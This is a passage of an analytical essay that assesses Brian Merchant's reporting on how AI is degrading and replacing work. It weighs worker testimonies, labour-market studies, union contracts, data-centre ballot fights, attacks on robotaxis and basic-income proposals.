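Most of these cases rest on executives' announcements, which Merchant has warned against relying on. He told Charter, a publication about the workplace, that there was "a wide gulf" between what technology bosses forecast and what was actually happening. In spring 2025 he therefore asked readers whose work AI had changed or taken to write to him. Their first-person accounts became the series *AI Killed My Job*. By July 2026 he had interviewed hundreds of workers, according to Bateman and Merchant.

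Merchant began with technology workers in June 2025, followed by translators in August, visual artists in September and copywriters in December. In *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*, Willison (2025) counts accounts from 12 people in the copywriters' instalment. In 2026 he turned to education.

Jacques Reulet ran customer support at a software company and wrote its product guides. In May 2025 he told Merchant that he spent most of his time training AI to do work he would once have trained people to do. He worried that junior staff would never get the experience that had led to his own job. Six months later the company dismissed him. He wrote that the chatbots had become "good enough", although the support team he used to run had won an award for its quality.

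One of the copywriters described going from feeling valued to being "relegated to someone who edits AI". Clients expected a steep discount for editing because they thought the machine had already done most of the work. The copywriter still had paid work, so a count of layoffs would not include them.

The stories from education are more about control. Lauren Krouse tutored at a community college that introduced an AI tutor over staff objections. The college cut her hours and she eventually quit. Caleb Polansky, an IT worker at Texas A&M University, resigned after managers threatened to dismiss him for refusing training in Microsoft's AI assistant. *Educators Say AI Is Hollowing Out Their Jobs From Both Ends* summarises the same collection, which also describes an essay-marking operation that used to employ 45 to 60 people during training periods and now employs 8 to 12. AI scores most of the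 essays, and people mark the ones it can't handle.

These accounts are good evidence of how work gets worse. Reulet describes an employer turning a manager of people into a manager of bots and then removing the manager, a sequence that a statistician would probably miss. Similar stories from different trades also make it hard to blame the process on one bad boss. But the series can't show how common these experiences are, because it drew on an appeal for people whose jobs AI had killed, and a translator who is busier than ever would have no reason to reply. Freelancers also can't always know why a client stopped calling.

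In *Why office workers are turning against AI* (September 2026), Merchant discusses a larger sample, from a study of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. In 2019, 81 per cent of the reviews that mentioned AI were positive about it, but by 2026 only 43 per cent were, and 53 per cent were negative. Directors and more senior managers were the most enthusiastic, while reviews by insurance claims adjusters were 98 per cent negative. Merchant concludes that people's feelings about AI at work probably depend on how much power they have there. He points out that a boss can use AI to draft a memo and shrug off a mistake, but an accountant told to use it still has to answer for the figures.

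That is plausible, and the reasons people gave partly support it. Only 20 per cent of the complaints were about AI replacing workers, while 14 per cent were about managers forcing the tools on staff and 10 per cent were about surveillance or the use of AI to write to employees. But software engineers and recruiters, who don't run the company, also leaned positive, and 9 per cent of the complaints were that the employer was moving too slowly on AI. As Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) notes, Glassdoor's reviewers also select themselves, so the figures describe people who felt strongly enough to write.

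### What the labour market shows

Merchant wrote that autumn that the jobs apocalypse had arrived, "kind of". In *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, Merchant (2026) wrote that AI was mostly making workers miserable, not replacing tens of millions of them. The official figures are consistent with his claim that AI had not replaced workers on that scale. Human Resources Director reported that US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had shrunk by 6,000. Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030, so he could still be right, but unemployment would have to more than double to reach the bottom of his range. The computer scientist Cal Newport reports that Amodei has softened his forecast and now expects AI to replace large parts of jobs instead of whole ones, and that Sam Altman was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse.

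Layoffs that employers blame on AI are still a small part of the total. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of them between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the 1.7 million or so people whom US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, though laid-off workers such as graphic designers are unlikely to get those jobs.

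These counts depend on the reasons employers choose to give for job cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) objects in its headline that labour data don't support blaming AI. If Merchant is right that employers use AI as a pretext, even the small counts are too high. But they could also be too low, because they omit contractors who lose work and graduates who can't find jobs.

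Studies that don't rely on announcements disagree, partly because they cover different years. The economist Anders Humlum and a colleague studied Danish workers in occupations exposed to chatbots and found no effect on earnings or hours in 2023 and 2024. Humlum told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him. As late as May 2026, MIT Technology Review's short answer to whether research showed AI had begun to take over office work was "No", in a passage quoted by the journalist Mathew Ingram. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of executives saw no effect on employment, and almost as many saw none on productivity.

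The strongest evidence of harm concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford, used American payroll records from ADP. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to those in less exposed jobs, after allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026) gives a newer figure from the Stanford payroll research, a fall of 16 per cent in just over a year. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, is more cautious. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young ones.

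This pattern matches Amodei's forecast in affecting entry-level jobs, though not in size. It also exposes a gap in Merchant's method, because someone who never gets a first job as a programmer has no employer to review on Glassdoor and no lost job to describe. If employers mainly use AI to avoid hiring, testimonies from existing workers will make degradation look like the main effect and replacement look rarer than it is.

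### The people behind the machines

Merchant also argues that AI replaces less labour than it appears to, because companies hide some of the work people still do. Google pays contractors to rate search results and its AI systems' answers, which helps improve both. WIRED reported in September 2025 that a Google contractor, GlobalLogic, had laid off more than 200 people doing this work during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some of them believed their ratings were training an automatic system to replace them.

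In his September post, Merchant also points to the human labour behind Waymo, Google's sister company, which operates self-driving cars. When a car can't interpret something, such as a confusing road closure, it sends a question to a remote worker, who advises it but does not steer. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of around 3,000 cars.

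So people still do some of the work, and moving it from a local driver to a cheaper worker overseas is just the sort of decision Merchant describes. But the ratio also counts against him, because one assistant for every 43 cars is far fewer workers than one driver in each. A system that relies on hidden workers isn't fully automatic, but it can still save a lot of labour.

### Whether "good enough" is still the right description

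Merchant's position seems inconsistent. If AI is only an excuse for layoffs, it can't also be killing jobs, yet he blames management for the losses and calls his series *AI Killed My Job*.

His answer is that AI doesn't have to do a job well to damage it. The output only has to be cheap and passable, and the manager or client then decides that passable will do. Suppose a translator earns 10 cents a word, and a client switches to machine translation and offers 4 cents a word to correct it. If correcting takes 60 per cent as long as translating, the translator's hourly pay falls by a third:

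0.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.67

AI has saved some work, but the client has cut pay by more than that saving. An employer can also get a discount without using AI, if workers believe it could replace them. This resolves most of the contradiction. Klarna and Duolingo accepted lower quality to save money, so AI and management both contributed. DOGE needed AI only as an excuse. Merchant would be clearer if he distinguished between AI as a pretext and AI as a cheap substitute, because they lead to different predictions. If AI is a pretext, someone will eventually have to do the work, but if it is a cheap substitute, the old rates may never come back.

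The argument about mediocre output was strongest in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring the training of new models but only 25 per cent for writing the code that delivers models to users, so dismissing all the staff would be a mistake. The figures also come from a company that sells agents, and they cover work that its own engineers know how to delegate. Still, the overall success rate doubled in seven months, so the agents will not stay mediocre at the same tasks for long.

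That is consistent with Merchant's claim that managers decide, since someone at OpenAI still chooses whether to hire fewer researchers or attempt more research. But it undermines his expectation that AI will mostly make workers miserable instead of replacing them. That expectation depends on employers continuing to need people to correct AI's work. Klarna went back to hiring because customers noticed the difference. If customers stop noticing, a company that keeps its staff will be paying more than its competitors for the same service, and a manager who wants to keep them will find it much harder.

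## What Merchant wants done

A manager under pressure from competitors can't resist alone, so any remedy has to bind the competitors too. Merchant wants the people affected by a technology to have power over whether and how anyone uses it. In a conversation with Jon Bateman, he said that what matters is "the level of democracy that the worker has over the technology". He has no full programme, and said in the same conversation that he should spend more time writing a political manifesto. For now, he would start with unions.

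### Union contracts

His favourite precedent is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, was already negotiating with the studios when its members began to worry about generative AI. Within months, according to Brookings, AI went from an obscure issue to a rallying cry. The writers struck for nearly 150 days and won a contract that stops studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from forcing writers to use it, according to CNN (2023). Studios must also tell writers when material they give them was generated wholly or partly by AI, according to Fortune (2023). Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

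The contract's definitions matter most. Under them, AI output is neither "literary material", the scripts and treatments that earn writers pay and credit, nor "source material", such as a novel that a film adapts. A studio that generates a rough script and hires someone to fix it must therefore treat that person as the first writer and pay the full fee, not the lower fee for a rewrite. Translators have no such protection when clients offer them less for "correcting" a machine's output.

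Merchant wrote in his Los Angeles Times column that the strike was the first workplace battle between humans and AI, and that the humans had won. They did win on pay and credit, but they didn't settle whether AI could be trained on their scripts. The guild only reserved the right to argue that such training was illegal.

He gave Bateman a second example, the PEN Guild, which represents journalists at Politico. Its contract requires management to give notice and negotiate before introducing AI that seriously affects their work. Management broke the agreement, and in late 2025 an arbitrator ruled for the union. Merchant admits that this process is slow and far from ideal, but it gave the journalists a way to object that most office workers lack.

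Merchant wants to organise more American workers into unions. Only about a tenth of them belong to one, and about 6 per cent in the private sector. He calls organising a slog, and says it is "a place to start". But many of the illustrators, copywriters and translators he has interviewed are freelancers, and American competition law generally treats independent contractors who agree on prices as a cartel. Screenwriters also move from job to job, but the law treats them as employees, and their contract covers all the big studios, so none can undercut the others by ignoring it. The restrictions on Politico, by contrast, don't bind its rivals.

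A contract can also protect people who already have jobs at the expense of those who don't. An employer that can't replace its staff with AI may stop hiring instead, and the evidence of harm to young workers is strongest in hiring. The Hollywood contract partly addresses this by setting minimum numbers of writers for many television series. Brookings describes a writer who supported the AI demands because he feared losing the career ladder he was climbing. But no contract can make a studio commission more series. Merchant and Bateman talked about new graduates, but not about whether union contracts might shut them out. The Luddites' seven-year apprenticeship had the same problem, since it protected the trade partly by keeping other people out.

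### Who writes the rules

Merchant cites Uber as a warning about slow regulation. The company avoided taxi rules by claiming to be a software firm, while investors covered its losses. By the time governments acted, it was big enough to help write the new rules.

California's Proposition 22 shows how. A 2019 state law threatened to make most ride-hailing drivers employees, with a minimum wage and the right to form a union. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies spent more than $200 million on a ballot measure that kept drivers as contractors, and about 59 per cent of voters approved it in November 2020. It guarantees drivers 120 per cent of the minimum wage, but only from accepting a trip to completing it. If the minimum wage is $16 and a driver spends 25 of 40 hours on trips, the guarantee works out like this, before tips and a mileage allowance:

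25 × $19.20 = $480, or $12 for each hour logged on

Amending the measure also requires a seven-eighths vote of the legislature. The state's highest court upheld the measure in 2024, but a law passed in 2025 lets ride-hailing drivers unionise while remaining contractors. That law could be more useful than the Hollywood contract to the freelancers Merchant writes about, because it gives bargaining rights to people who are not employees.

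Proposition 22 is awkward for Merchant's argument about democracy, because the companies won the vote. He can fairly answer that their money won it, and that most of the voters were passengers, not drivers. But then "the people affected" can't mean the whole public, and he has no rule for deciding whose wishes should count more.

Merchant wants AI companies to ask artists for permission to use their work and to pay them for it. Lawsuits have so far led to payment more than to a requirement for permission. In June 2025 federal judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but had no right to build a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta against a group of authors, but said that training on books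 without permission would often be illegal if authors could show that it damaged the market for their work.

Paying authors for piracy doesn't let them refuse to have their work used for AI training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company can buy one copy of a novel and train on it even if the novelist objects. Copywriters who signed over their rights to a client usually can't sue.

In an essay on driverless cars that Defector republished in 2024, Merchant discusses a California bill that would have required a human operator in self-driving trucks. It had support from both parties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023. Around the same time, a state commission allowed more robotaxis in San Francisco over the objections of city officials and firefighters. Merchant sees both decisions as examples of governments ignoring the public. The bill would have saved drivers' jobs by removing much of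 the reason to automate the trucks, so it was closer to blocking the technology than to sharing control of it, which is what he usually recommends.

### Saying no to data centres

Some people now use "Luddite" as a compliment. The writer Douglas Rushkoff, who interviewed Merchant in *What Would Luddites Say About Waymo Cars?* (2024), says "thank you" when someone calls him one. Teenagers in Brooklyn founded a Luddite Club in 2021 and swapped their smartphones for flip phones, mainly to protect their own attention, which is not quite Merchant's cause. The graduates who booed their commencement speakers in 2026 are closer to it. Bateman compared them to apprentices who finished their training just as the factories arrived, and Merchant agreed that the two were "really similar".

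Opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, is much larger. Atmos' *Welcome to the Data Center Election* counts at least 375 data-centre bills introduced by mid-July 2026, more than in the previous three years combined. About three quarters sought to restrict the industry. In November, data centres lost 40 of the 41 local votes on them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cites worries about electricity bills, land use and local control.

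Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, was delighted. He wrote that all but one of the measures halted, paused or banned data centres. This slightly overstates the case, because the news report he quotes includes a measure in Perry, Ohio, that set conditions on companies seeking tax breaks. He also wrote that Elon Musk had spent $212 million supporting the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, who was losing by twelve points at the time of writing. Musk's spending failed, unlike the spending on Proposition 22 six years earlier. The winner, James Talarico, wants to end a tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

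Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology lobby group, replied that AI and data centres ranked last of the five issues in an exit poll, at 23 per cent. Merchant answered that 23 per cent is a lot, and that voters connect data centres with inequality and billionaires' influence on elections. He concedes that most voters were probably thinking more about prices, the war and Donald Trump. The 40 victories also came in places where opponents had already organised enough to get a measure on the ballot. But the hostility extends beyond those places. Merchant's notes to *Data centers, AI, and the 2026 elections* (2026) link to a Heatmap report that 75 per cent of Americans oppose data centres in their area.

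He argues there that data centres are "a stand-in" for what is wrong with the American economy and democracy. Selinger and Ramjee (2026), in *Americans Shrugged Off Surveillance. Then Came Flock and Data Centers*, explain the opposition more simply, by the fact that people can see data centres. Both explanations can be right, but blocking a data centre doesn't help everyone who objects to AI. Residents who block one get a say over their land and electricity, but this does nothing for an insurance clerk whose manager forces AI on the office, because the software can run on computers somewhere else.

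Data centres serve hospitals and laboratories as well as chatbots, and a local ban can't stop AI-generated junk while allowing drug discovery. Merchant told Bateman that he would welcome less "cheap crap" and AI-generated slop. That is a reasonable answer about consumer goods, but it doesn't justify delaying a patient's treatment. He also wants workers to negotiate over AI, which is a better answer because a hospital union could accept a diagnostic tool while refusing staff cuts.

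Bateman also asked whether China would overtake a country that restrained AI. Merchant called that argument at least 90 per cent specious and said it worried him less than anything else. He pointed to China's existing surveillance and America's own use of AI in war, and doubted that a Chinese lead would make things worse. His answer doesn't address economic competition, which is hardly a reason to deny screenwriters a contract but is a more serious objection to stopping data centres nationwide.

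### The burning cars

In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed an empty driverless Waymo taxi and set it on fire. In an essay about the attack, Merchant described people who had never asked for the cars and "did not vote to let them onto their streets". He wrote that the Luddites had used hammers as "a tactic of last resort" because "democracy was off the table". If nobody in power listened, he wrote, more cars might be destroyed.

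Merchant offers this as an explanation and a prediction. He doesn't tell anyone to burn a car, and he has said elsewhere that nobody needs hammers yet. But he doesn't condemn the attack either, and he warmly calls it a "carnivalesque display of defiance" and a "participatory dismantling". Rushkoff took a clearer position when introducing his interview with Merchant. He understood the glee but couldn't condone violence "even against stuff", because he thought it led to violence against people.

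Merchant's evidence about motives is weak, and he admits at the start that nobody knew exactly why the crowd attacked the car. An eyewitness he quotes said the car was holding up traffic when someone jumped on the bonnet, and that some bystanders were shocked. Merchant argues that the attack wasn't mere hooliganism, because nobody gathered to destroy the ordinary cars parked around the city. But crowds do burn ordinary cars, as The New Republic's *The Symbolic Power of Burning Waymo Robotaxis* points out in discussing later attacks.

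Those attacks took place in Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids. Fortune (2025) reported that no passengers or employees were hurt. Merchant went to see the wrecks and reported that protesters were calling the vehicles "spy cars" (quoted in *Capitalism Without Humans*, In These Times). He noted that the cars can share data with the police, and that Google and other technology companies had made deals with the immigration authorities. The grievance concerned surveillance and had little to do with drivers' jobs.

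404 Media's *The New Luddites* (2026), an interview with Merchant, reports that by May 2026 people were also smashing delivery robots and licence-plate cameras, and threatening politicians who supported data centres. Merchant's own account of the Luddites should make him wary of where this leads, since he thinks they lost much of their support when they killed a mill owner.

Merchant's best defence of the San Francisco crowd was that the state had overruled the city, leaving residents no other recourse. The November elections weaken that defence, because people who can win 40 votes out of 41 still have peaceful options. By his own standard of last resort, they have no case for arson, at least over data centres.

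The cars may also save lives. Merchant's essay cites a woman whom a robotaxi dragged along a street in 2023, but that car belonged to Waymo's rival Cruise, and a human driver had hit her first. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had. A critic quoted by Longreads calls Waymo's safety data skewed because its cars avoided motorways and stayed in areas the company chose. The 2025 study allowed for much of that by comparing the cars with people driving on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo was studying its own product, but an 85 per cent gap is too large to dismiss. Merchant's principle gives residents a right to refuse the cars, and some pedestrians might die if they do.

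### Why a basic income would not satisfy him

Several AI leaders accept that their products may destroy many jobs, and propose compensating people. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Dario Amodei's suggestion that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Musk promises a "universal high income". Sam Altman, who backed a study of basic income in 2016, said in May 2026 that cash alone would not be enough, and now prefers giving citizens a stake in AI's profits or computing power.

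A post for the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, argues that proposals such as basic income treat job losses as inevitable and so hide the decisions that cause them. Merchant's argument about control implies the same objection. Companies would still decide what to automate, so a translator with a basic income would have more money but no more say over how the machine is used.

AI companies' revenue is also far too small to fund the payments. Paying $1,000 a month to some 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. Even if the government took all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, roughly $118 billion a year, each adult would get only about $440 a year. Amodei's plan depends on AI becoming far more profitable, or on taxing many other people.

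Still, the best case for a basic income is stronger than Merchant's supporters tend to admit. A basic income would reach two groups that his favourite remedy misses, freelancers who can't join a union and graduates who can't find work. It could also give workers some of the power he wants for them, because people who can pay the rent can turn down a bad job or stay on strike longer. Merchant even calls the Luddites' plan to tax machine-made cloth to support displaced workers "rather progressive". He has good reason to distrust a payment that companies offer in exchange for being left to do as they like, but much less reason to oppose one that workers win alongside a contract.
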